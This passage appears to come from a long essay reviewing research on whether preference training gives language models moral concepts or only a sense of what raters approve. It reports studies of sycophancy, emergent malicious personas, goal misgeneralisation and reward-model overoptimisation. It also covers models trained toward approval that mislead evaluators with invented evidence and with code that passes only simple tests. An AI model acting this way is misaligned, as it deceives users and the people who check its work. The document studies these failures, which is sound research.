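These examples show possible failures and are not predictions. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that could not fail, so they rejected any proposal for which they could conceive of a single failure. They thought it plausible at first sight that the simplest training would work, because the system already has to understand the situation, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer.

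The same reply applies to the 1,000 answers if pretraining has already supplied a representation of truth. Suppose that connecting the answer to this representation takes 20 bits, and building a model of these particular raters takes 400. Truth plus the list of exceptions then takes 306 bits, so the truth-tracking rule is shorter even though every error is systematic. However, a model that has learned to predict human writing has also had to predict what mistaken people say. If it already has a representation of what an ordinary reader would believe, and can connect the answer to that in 30 bits, then predicting the raters takes far fewer bits than truth plus the exceptions. The reply therefore works only if, after pretraining, truth takes many fewer bits to connect to the answer than the raters' opinions do.

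The calculation also simplifies how networks learn. Training doesn't search for the shortest description of the labels, although networks often learn simple patterns before complicated ones. A network can also leave the exceptions unlearned and get 5% of the labels wrong. This is more likely when developers stop training early or use methods that limit memorisation.

### From reward functions to concepts

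All these theorems concern reward functions and outputs, not directly what a network represents. Two reward models could give every possible answer the same score in different ways. One might work out whether the answer is true and then adjust for the raters' known weaknesses. The other might have learned many verbal patterns that add up to the same score. Only the first would have anything like a concept of truth, but no theorem about identifying reward functions could distinguish them, because their reward functions would be the same. Fodor's example of triangles and closed three-sided figures raised the same difficulty about sorting.

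A failure of identifiability also doesn't show that a learner lacks a concept. Children observe only what people do and say, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them too, yet they learn to distinguish what their parents want from what their parents get wrong. The theorem implies that children rely on something besides these observations. Whether a network has anything similar to rely on depends on its design and earlier training, which are intentionally outside the theorems' scope.

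Even a human simulator may need the concepts it seems to do without, just as a learner might have to represent how kind the care home actually is to predict Rosa's ratings. For example, a model needs the date of a treaty to predict which answer about that date a panel of historians will prefer. It would give the answer the same score whether it represented the date as a fact about the treaty or only as something historians say.

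## Comparing models before and after training on moral labels

The theorems about preference data don't cover what a network learned before anyone rated its answers. Researchers can study this earlier learning by testing a model before and after it trains on labels that record people's moral verdicts, or by training two different models on the same labels. If labels create a value concept, a model should lack the concept beforehand, and models trained on the same labels should end up similar. If labels only select and adjust a representation that pretraining already produced, researchers should be able to elicit it without the labels, and differences between pretrained models should persist.

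Most of these tests measure how well a model predicts the moral verdicts people would give. A clerk who has sorted ten thousand letters to an advice columnist might predict her next reply well without knowing why she calls one husband selfish and another merely tired, and without being kind to his own wife. Showing that a model represents a moral property, or acts on one, takes different evidence.

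### Delphi

In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a model they had trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank to give moral verdicts on everyday situations. The Norm Bank combines about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments from several earlier datasets (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, 2026). One entry concerns whether it is polite to quit a job with no notice. The Norm Bank's creators published it as a record of what participants thought, not as a standard to follow.

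Delphi agreed with people much more often than the general-purpose models of its day. In the first version of the paper, human evaluators accepted 92.1% of its verdicts, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3 when the prompt contained no examples. Jiang and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not by itself give them human values. However, GPT-3's score rose above 80% when its prompt included example verdicts. A few examples can show a model what kind of answer is expected, but they can't teach it much about right and wrong. Delphi's performance didn't come only from training on moral verdicts, since it began as a pretrained language model with extra training on common-sense questions.

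Delphi's answers were sensitive to context in ways that a list of bad words couldn't explain. For example, it called killing a bear wrong but accepted killing a bear to save a child. Yet users of the public demonstration found that they could reverse a verdict by adding a phrase that shouldn't have made a difference. When someone asked whether to commit genocide if it made everybody happy, Delphi approved. A person with the concept WRONG might be argued into a terrible conclusion, but adding a short phrase wouldn't usually be enough. Delphi evidently relied to some extent on whether a question sounded pleasant, although the bear example suggests that it also relied on something better.

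Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the Delphi project itself. They argued that a model trained on crowd workers' verdicts can at best describe what those workers approve of, and that Delphi's designers presented this description as moral judgments about what anyone should do. Pooling the verdicts also hid disagreement among the workers.

Jiang and colleagues made a more modest claim in their later assessment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2025), describing Delphi as a system trained to predict the moral judgments of American participants. They still thought it generalised better than off-the-shelf language models, but reported pervasive social biases and a limited awareness of other cultures. They also proposed combining judgments learned from people with explicit moral principles. The 2021 comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-3 is a poor guide to what later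 models learn from pretraining.

### Moral judgments without human labels

Alizadeh and colleagues tested newer models on the Norm Bank to find out whether models needed the human verdicts at all. They used the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 (with 8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B, before any instruction or preference training. Each model labelled a sample of 2,024 claims as true or false without access to anyone's answers.

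The method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with random labels on a few claims, then adds or changes labels step by step. It looks for a set in which the model can predict each label from the others, and it penalises contradictions, such as saying both that A is better than B and that B is better than A. Suppose a model is labelling four claims about privacy, such as that it's fine to read a flatmate's diary. When all four labels mark snooping as wrong, the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 given the other three, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to -0.42. If ICM reverses one label, that label's probability might fall to 0.1 and the others' to 0.7, lowering the total to -3.37. ICM will usually undo the change, but it sometimes accepts a worse set of labels to avoid getting stuck with its early guesses.

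ICM's labels agreed with the human labels at least 81% of the time for every model. When asked directly, the smaller Llama model did only slightly better than chance, and the larger one reached about 75%. The chat versions of the Llama models, which their developers had post-trained, did about 8 percentage points better than the pretrained versions, but still worse than ICM.

ICM also improved accuracy on ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios that cover several kinds of moral judgment. On common-sense morality, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for the smaller Llama model and from 67% to 96% for Mistral. On the utilitarian questions, it rose only from 52% to 60% for Llama and from 49% to 60% for Mistral. Those questions involve choosing the more pleasant of two events, for example whether a game of hide-and-seek is better if it makes a little brother giggle or if it tires him out enough to nap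 without whining. A model may be good at moral judgment and still get this wrong because it lacks information about young children.

Nobody told the models which acts were wrong during this procedure, so the improvement must have come from ICM making better use of something they had already learned. Human labels added little. On the Norm Bank, models trained on their own ICM labels did slightly better than those trained on human labels in three of four cases. On ETHICS, human labels beat the raw ICM labels, but training on the ICM labels closed the gap on most tasks. The comparison is imperfect because Alizadeh and colleagues describe the models trained on human labels as starting from chat versions, while ICM starts from pretrained ones.

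They also used ICM to train a reward model. ICM labelled 4,000 examples from a set of about 199,000. A first reward model, trained on those examples, labelled the rest, and they trained a final one on the whole set. The final model's accuracy on new moral judgments was between 71.3% and 75.4%, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels. A model therefore seems able to learn to predict ordinary moral verdicts without approval signals collected for that purpose.

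But the pretraining text was full of approval and disapproval, and the answer keys for both benchmarks consist of people's verdicts. A model that represented "what most people online would call wrong" could do as well as one that represented wrongness. ICM can't separate the two, since ordinary opinion is also fairly coherent. Alizadeh and colleagues cite a similar objection to an earlier method, that labels can be consistent because they follow some irrelevant feature. They add that ICM works only when a concept is already salient to the pretrained model. This bears on the earlier calculation of whether a rule that tracks truth is easier to learn than one that models the raters. Pretraining evidently makes something that predicts moral verdicts easy to reach, but it could represent either wrongness or what most people would call wrong.

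A further test shows how easily moral and factual questions can be confused. The researchers combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, and counted it as an error when a model failed to affirm a group's rights. Pretrained models made errors in 12% of cases, chat models in 10% and ICM in 4%. All of them did better when the statements said what rights people should have than when they said what rights people do have. This may be because statements of the second kind are sometimes factually false. A model that denied that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country would be marked wrong, though it might only be reporting the facts.

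### Whether a record of moral talk is enough

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, give a philosophical reason to expect that pretrained models need no moral teaching. They treat a concept as a network of relations through which one experience points to another. A child learns FAIR by connecting it with effort, reward, impartiality and the times people say "That's unfair!" They call values "social objects", which exist only through a community's long history of using and disputing them. They suggest that all written text, taken together, is a very good model of this shared system of meanings. Since a language model approximates that text, it already grasps morality "in concept" before anyone aligns it. On this view, preference training removes more than it adds, because it leaves the model with the particular values of whoever aligned it.

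The argument depends heavily on the assumption that text represents society. Pock and colleagues accept that the datasets contain little from communities with strong oral traditions, and that models may reflect even the written record badly. Much of what people know about values may also never be written down. For example, a family can teach its children loyalty by visiting a difficult grandmother every Sunday, without anyone using the word.

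Even a complete record of moral talk might not be enough for a model to acquire a moral concept. In terms of Margolis's comparison between concepts and files, pretraining could fill the file for FAIR with good notes while the file remained connected only to what people call fair. Pock and colleagues would probably answer that there is nothing further for it to connect to, since fairness consists entirely of shared meanings. But on most theories, someone who has a concept can also misapply it, and their view makes it hard to see how a model could ever be mistaken. They imagine a model like Delphi that labels helping a friend spread fake news acceptable, and they suggest treating its answer as a sign of a moral outlook that exists in society, rather than immediately correcting it. If every odd verdict can be treated this way, no verdict would count against a model's having the concept.

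### How earlier representations affect what ratings teach

Even if pretraining supplies useful representations, ratings could still play a large role by connecting those representations with approval. How well they do so may depend on whether the model groups actions as people do. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. People rated each action from 0 to 100 for morality, honesty, compassion and seven other qualities. Another group rated how similar the actions were to one another.

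The learner in these experiments was a simple program. It received a fixed table showing how similar each pair of actions was, taken from people or from one of 20 language models. It could learn only how to turn those similarities into predicted ratings. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions and received a noisy version of its human rating. It trained on 25 actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

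A simple case from their mathematical analysis shows why similarity matters. A learner has seen ratings y₁ and y₂ for two actions, measured from the average, and must predict the rating of a third. If the third action is equally similar to both, the prediction is

ŷ = c(y₁ + y₂)/(v + d),

where c is the similarity between the new action and each old one, d is the similarity between the two old ones, and v is each action's variance. Suppose the old actions are two small thefts from shops, each rated 30 points below average, and the new one is leaving a taxi without paying. With v = 1, d = 0.5 and c = 0.6, the learner predicts a rating 24 points below average. If it sees hardly any resemblance between thefts from shops and unpaid taxis, so that c = 0.1, it predicts only 4 points below. Both learners received the same disapproval, but only the one with the more human sense of similarity carried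 it over to the taxi.

The experiments mostly bore this out. The more closely a language model's similarities matched people's, the better the learner chose among new actions, except when it was learning how difficult they were. Wynn and colleagues also blended each model's similarities with the human ones, and every model did better as the human share increased. As a control, they gave the learner a table in which actions were similar if their descriptions were about the same length. The results for new actions included these:

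| Rating the learner had to learn | Correlation between human-like similarities and performance | Average rating of its choices with human similarities | Average rating of its choices with length-based similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 71.3 | 51.6 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 71.9 | 47.9 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 57.5 | 39.6 |
| Effect on popularity | 0.45 | 57.6 | 40.7 |
| Effect on social status | 0.55 | 53.9 | 41.5 |

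Grouping actions as humans do helped the learner about as much with popularity and social status, which are close to being approved of, as with honesty and compassion. It therefore makes many kinds of ratings easier to learn from, but it doesn't favour a value concept over an approval concept. The concept the learner acquires still depends on which question the raters answered.

The human table may also have contained some moral information already, because people judging how similar two actions are may notice that both are wrong. Someone who rates stealing a quarter as similar to picking up illegal items at the post office has probably noticed this. If so, the learner didn't have to discover that these actions belong together. Because the researchers kept the table fixed, the experiment could measure only how ratings work with existing representations, not whether they can produce new ones.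 All the actions also came from the justice section of ETHICS, and the raters were English-speaking Americans.

### What reward models score highest and lowest

A reward model gives a number to any answer, so researchers can examine its preferences more directly than an assistant's. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten public reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every item in its vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000 words and word fragments, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000.

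In one small Gemma-based reward model, forms of "love", "wonder", "hope" and "joy" scored highest, and "massacres", "murdering" and "Hitler" were among the lowest. "Pathologist" also scored near the bottom, next to "killers", even though there is nothing bad about studying disease. The word often appears in sentences about corpses, so its low score is easier to explain if the model was responding to the contexts in which a word appears rather than to whether the thing it names is good or bad.

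More troublingly, Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically gave low scores to references to gay people, Black people and Jews, possibly as a side effect of harmlessness training. Raters reject hateful answers, which often name the group they attack. A reward model could fit those choices partly by penalising mentions of the group, even though the raters were objecting to the hatred.

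The reward models also overvalued common words, and changing the wording of the question affected their scores in ways that resemble human framing effects. Developers don't normally train reward models on one-word answers from an entire vocabulary, so these scores may not predict how a model would compare two ordinary paragraphs. But they help show which cues the model relies on when the preference data give little guidance.

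### The same preferences on two base models

One developer had trained two of these reward models on the same preference data, starting one from Gemma and the other from Llama. Among answers to the question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this was a general pattern and where it came from.

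The researchers used lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency" (individual goals and success) or "communion" (relationships with other people). Across 27 positive versions of the question, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring words included five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama-based models' top ten included 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

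The same difference appeared in the language models that the reward models had started from. The researchers measured how probable each word was as an answer, in versions with instruction training and versions with only pretraining. In both versions, Llama gave higher probability to words about agency, and Gemma to words about communion.

They also found a way to compare two language models by treating one as the result of preference training on the other. As in direct preference optimisation, the reward for an answer is r = τ log(new/old) + a constant, where "old" and "new" are the answer's probabilities before and after training. If Gemma supplies the old probabilities and Llama the new ones, r shows which answers a reward model would have to favour to turn Gemma into Llama.

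Used directly, this formula gives enormous scores to junk that neither model would write. The researchers therefore multiplied the log of the ratio by the average of the two probabilities. If Gemma answers "Love" half the time and Llama 10% of the time, the weighted score is 0.3 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about -0.48. A word whose probability falls from one in a billion to one in a trillion scores almost zero, even though its ratio is much more extreme. In the actual comparison, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, above only a piece of text formatting. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models the researchers tested, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

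Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both families, varying the source and amount of preference data between runs but keeping the data and settings the same for each family. The difference appeared again, and they call it "surprisingly durable". Preference data alone therefore do not determine the values a reward model expresses. Very few raters can have been asked to choose between love and freedom, and where the data lack such comparisons, a reward model probably keeps the ordering it inherited. Similarly, even unlimited comparisons of some outcomes do not determine the value of others.

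The result concerns how much weight a reward model gives to each value, and perhaps only how readily it produces the word. It doesn't show that one model family has the concept LOVE and the other lacks it, since two people can understand love and freedom equally well and still disagree about which matters more. Still, if training on labels created value concepts from nothing, it would be odd for such a specific difference between the families to remain after both were trained on identical labels.

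### From single words to choices

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in how models decide what to say. They gave models situations where, for example, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks an expert how it tasted. The model chose a reply from eight options. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to pick an indirect reply, such as that the cake was "not amazing".

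To interpret the replies, the researchers used a formula that psychologists had developed for human politeness:

U = w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression.

Informativeness measures how well the listener can work out the true opinion, and kindness measures how good the reply will make her feel. Impression measures how well the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights on these three measures that best explain a model's replies show how it trades them off. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on each of two feedback datasets, with each of two training methods, and estimated the weights throughout training.

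As expected, the models put more weight on informativeness after training on a dataset that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions, and generally put more on kindness after training on one that emphasised harmlessness. But Qwen put more weight on informativeness than Llama with every dataset and method, and the two did not converge when trained on the same feedback. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. The models had received instruction training before the experiment, so the difference between them may not all come from pretraining. The researchers trained the models for only one pass through each dataset, and much longer training might have brought the two closer.

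These weights describe what a model chooses to say, and several internal processes could produce them. A model might give little weight to kindness because it represents hurt feelings poorly, or because it represents them well but they have little effect on its answer. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, provide some evidence that a model can represent a value well and still give it little weight. They asked reward models, and language models acting as judges, to pick the answer a particular user would prefer. When the prompt included only the user's relevant values and tastes, the best models were right more than 99% of the time. With the user's full profile, which contained about 200 statements of values, accuracy fell below 75%. When a user's values favoured one answer and matters of style, such as length or warmth, favoured the other, the models tended to pick the one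 that style favoured.

The figure is as high as 99% partly because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had chosen perfectly given the relevant information. Even so, the same models could often recognise which answer expressed a value but then fail to use that knowledge when other information could also affect their choice. Reward models that received no information about the user also favoured secular values and long, confident answers. A developer who used one of them to train an assistant might therefore reinforce confidence, even though the reward model could detect which value an answer expressed.

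Training directly on moral labels raises the same problem. Zeng and Mai (2026), in *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, merged ETHICS with two other collections of moral judgments and fine-tuned language models on the result. In their evaluation, a model first states how far it agrees with a value, then chooses between two actions, only one of which fits that value. A model that endorses helpfulness but picks the unhelpful action has learned to talk about the value better than to apply it. They report that the share of moral data in the training mix influenced performance on these tasks, but they call their observations preliminary. A smaller model also predicted many of the labels, to fill in judgments that the original datasets lacked. And since the model being tested only selects a description of an action, it could pass both parts by predicting which answers people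 would approve of.

### Changing a representation to see what happens

A pattern inside a network can correlate with moral content without the network using it, just as umbrellas indicate rain without causing it. To test whether the network uses the pattern, researchers try to change it while the model is running and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues found directions in models' internal activity for traits that included "evil" and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. For each trait, they instructed a model to show it and then to avoid it, and subtracted the average activity in the second case from the average in the first. Adding the "evil" direction while the model wrote made its answers more malicious, and adding the sycophancy direction made them more flattering. The models therefore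 had internal states connected with these traits that could control what they wrote. But the models had already been through instruction training, so the experiment doesn't show when those states arose.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Training on bad examples in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers found that this training strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the feature in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

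This is the most direct evidence here that later training can select an existing representation instead of building one. The bad examples did not cover malice in general, and a few hundred good ones could hardly have taught the model decency from scratch. However, the training data were not moral labels, and a feature that responds to villains' speech may represent a style of speech more than moral wrongness. Researchers could tell these apart by testing whether the feature also responds to a cruel act that a narrator describes politely, and whether changing the feature affects the model's judgment of that act as well as its speech.

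## Experiments that separate approval from what it was meant to indicate

A test that separates truth from approval needs cases in which the two differ and a way to check the truth without asking the raters. Few studies of language models have both. The earliest experiments of this kind used video games, whose designers know exactly what earns the reward.

### Learning a correlate of the goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end. This is an example of goal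 misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for.

The reward in this experiment was always correct. The network learned to move right because doing so earned as many points in training as going for the coin and was apparently easier to learn. So a learner can pick up a correlate of the target even from a reward signal with no errors.

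In another game, the network learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. I would find it hard to call this an error, since nothing in its training favoured shape over colour. A third game rewarded the network for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so every key was useful. When keys outnumbered chests, the network still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, as if keys were worth having for themselves and not just for opening chests.

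In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of each level, and the trained agent then found coins in any position. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin after further practice in altered levels, without any information about rewards in those levels. Even Langosco and colleagues' original agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. The problem was harder to fix in mazes, where an agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading there until the area in which the cheese could appear was quite large.

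This remedy is only partly available for human ratings. Varied questions can teach a model to prefer true answers to long ones, because a well-informed rater will sometimes choose a short true answer over a long false one. But the ratings never reward truth over the rater's own approval. In the levels with a randomly placed coin, reaching the coin still earned the reward, whereas a rater who approves of a false answer rewards that answer.

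### When the score rises and quality falls

Language models usually train on a reward model's scores rather than on human judgments, so they can drift from what raters approve of, as well as from what that approval was meant to indicate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the drift from raters' approval in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the expense of human labels, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of the raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a language model for the proxies' scores.

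The proxy score kept rising as they optimised. The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. For this method, the gold score closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the improvement in the gold score and d measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the original model's. More precisely, d is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the proxy.

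If α is 1 and β is 0.2, picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.43 and an improvement of 1.25, which is almost the highest possible. Picking the best of 60,000 gives a d of about 3.16, and the improvement drops to 1.16, even though the proxy scores the chosen answers higher. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it at 60,000.

Simple random error in the proxy wouldn't explain the drop. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points higher on the proxy is then on average 1 point better on the gold score. Further optimisation would raise the average gold score by less than the proxy score, but would never lower it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have some other form or that something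 besides noise is involved. One possibility is that strong optimisation finds kinds of answer that the proxy consistently overrates.

The gold score also comes from a reward model, so the experiment separates a stand-in for approval from an imitation of that stand-in. It does not separate approval from truth or kindness. A language model that had learned what the gold model scores highly could have kept the gold score high. The decline is therefore evidence that the language model came to rely on quirks of the proxy, and it is as much evidence against the language model having learned a concept of approval as against it having learned a value concept.

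Training the proxy on more comparisons improves results, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score they could reach by selecting from up to 8,192 answers. The improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the improvement by only about 40%. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but a straight line fitted badly. The trend persisted when the researchers randomly changed about a third of the labels.

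Another option is to train the language model more cautiously. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the true reward may differ from the proxy's by a limited amount. For each possible true reward, they measure how far the policy falls short of the best one, and they try to minimize the largest shortfall. The gold score peaked at 1.43 with their method, at 1.27 and 1.20 with two standard methods, and at only 0.79 with a method that guarded against the lowest possible reward rather than the largest shortfall. Their method keeps the language model closer to what the gold model would approve of, which helps with truth or kindness only if the gold model's standards are good.

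### Whether raters reward agreement

When a user states a false belief, the assistant can either correct him or agree with him, which lets researchers separate truth from one kind of approval. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether human ratings reward correction or agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of crowd workers' preferences, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They then used these features to predict which answer the worker had preferred.

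The predictions were right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreeing with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, but truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. No single feature changed those chances by more than about 6 percentage points. Training on these ratings would therefore somewhat reward both agreeing with users and telling them the truth.

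Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained on both human and AI judgments, which Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The reward model scored an answer that agreed with the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. But the comparison favoured agreement, because each agreeing answer was the one that a different reward model had scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, while the brief correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it above the agreeing answer.

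On the hardest misconceptions, however, the reward model chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Difficulty here means how likely Claude 2 thought each misconception was to be true. If the reward model shared Claude 2's mistakes, some of these choices may reflect ignorance rather than a preference for agreement.

Crowd workers showed a similar pattern. They usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't allowed to look anything up, and they didn't hold the misconceptions, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement. Their mistakes resemble that of the rater who didn't know the date of the treaty.

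The reward model consistently picked less sycophantic answers when the prompt included an exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. This required no further training, so the model could evidently already detect something related to truth but gave it too little weight when it scored answers normally. Even with the added exchange, it did much worse than an ideal judge that always preferred the truthful answer.

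Optimising for the original reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often and were less influenced by wrong suggestions. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback to their preferences. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training probably contributed.

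Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore considered whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They used a language model to grade answers from three preference datasets, after checking that its grades matched people's about 92% of the time. In hh-rlhf, crowd workers judge answers as if they had written the requests. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment collects the choices of annotators in five countries. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

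| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Disputed, about morality or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Wrong, about morality or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | -2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. The preference for agreement was weak overall and often strongest where agreement was appropriate, which is evidence against the simple theory that human ratings teach models to flatter.

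Chatbot Arena is an exception for mistaken claims about morality or relationships. Its voters liked corrections of these claims less than crowd workers did, perhaps because the voters were often judging corrections of their own views. For example, a man who asks for help with an angry letter to his sister may vote against an answer that points out he started the quarrel, even if someone else would find it honest and useful. But the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

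Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that ratings can teach a bad habit even when they reward agreement for good reasons. If most users in a dataset are right, a model could learn that agreeing earns approval without learning to check whether the user is right. This would be the same kind of error as an agent learning to run to the end of the level.

### More convincing answers that are no more correct

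Sharma and colleagues' raters compared answers that researchers had prepared. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined how a model's own answers change when it trains on an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. They measured both whether the answers were correct and whether people thought they were.

One task used long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens, each with a question and two possible answers. The model, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, had to choose an answer and argue for it. Several people with no time limit had already established the correct answer. The researchers trained the model with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgments of arguments about similar passages and one that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes.

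The second task was programming, with a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder. There were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated how people checked programs. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Training therefore rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, 34 on average. The reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness. Two people's verdicts correlated at only 0.63.

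The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. These evaluators had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know whether an output was produced before or after the training. The researchers used these verdicts only to measure the effect of the training.

| | Reading, reward model from similar judgments | Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
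|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in outputs that evaluators accepted | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row of the table includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them slightly more, so less effort doesn't explain the increase either. The trained models gave more coherent arguments for wrong answers, with more convincing invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and more likely to pass simple tests.

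For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Correctness improved, while evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell, and their tendency to accept wrong outputs increased much less than after the first training. The problem therefore came mainly from what the first training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning in general. The effect on approval in the reading task is partly due to the models' arguments, which this training did nothing to improve, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure.

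The experiment is good evidence that training on something close to approval can increase approval without increasing correctness, but weaker evidence that the models acquired a concept of approval. A program that handles simple inputs passes most simple tests, whoever writes them, so the programming model didn't need to represent its evaluators. The reading model could have learned a persuasive style for true and false answers alike. To distinguish these explanations from an approval concept, the researchers would have had to vary who was judging and check whether the model adapted its answers.

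The reading model may also have had little chance to work out the correct answers. Wen and colleagues list its input during training as the question and the answer options, without the passage, although they also describe arguments that pick out misleading fragments of the passage. If the model had to answer without the passage, improving its arguments was one of the few ways it could earn more reward. A model that could read the passage might have become both more accurate and more persuasive.

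The researchers also looked for signs inside the models that an output was wrong. Their method did little better than chance, though it had worked almost perfectly on another model, which its developers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Unlike the car dealer who knows that the gearbox is failing, the models may not have represented their outputs as wrong, or they may have done so in a way that the method couldn't detect.

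Both models were small by 2026 standards, and the two tasks concern correctness rather than kindness or cruelty. Evaluators with more time or better tools might have caught more errors.

### Training on labels and training on reasons

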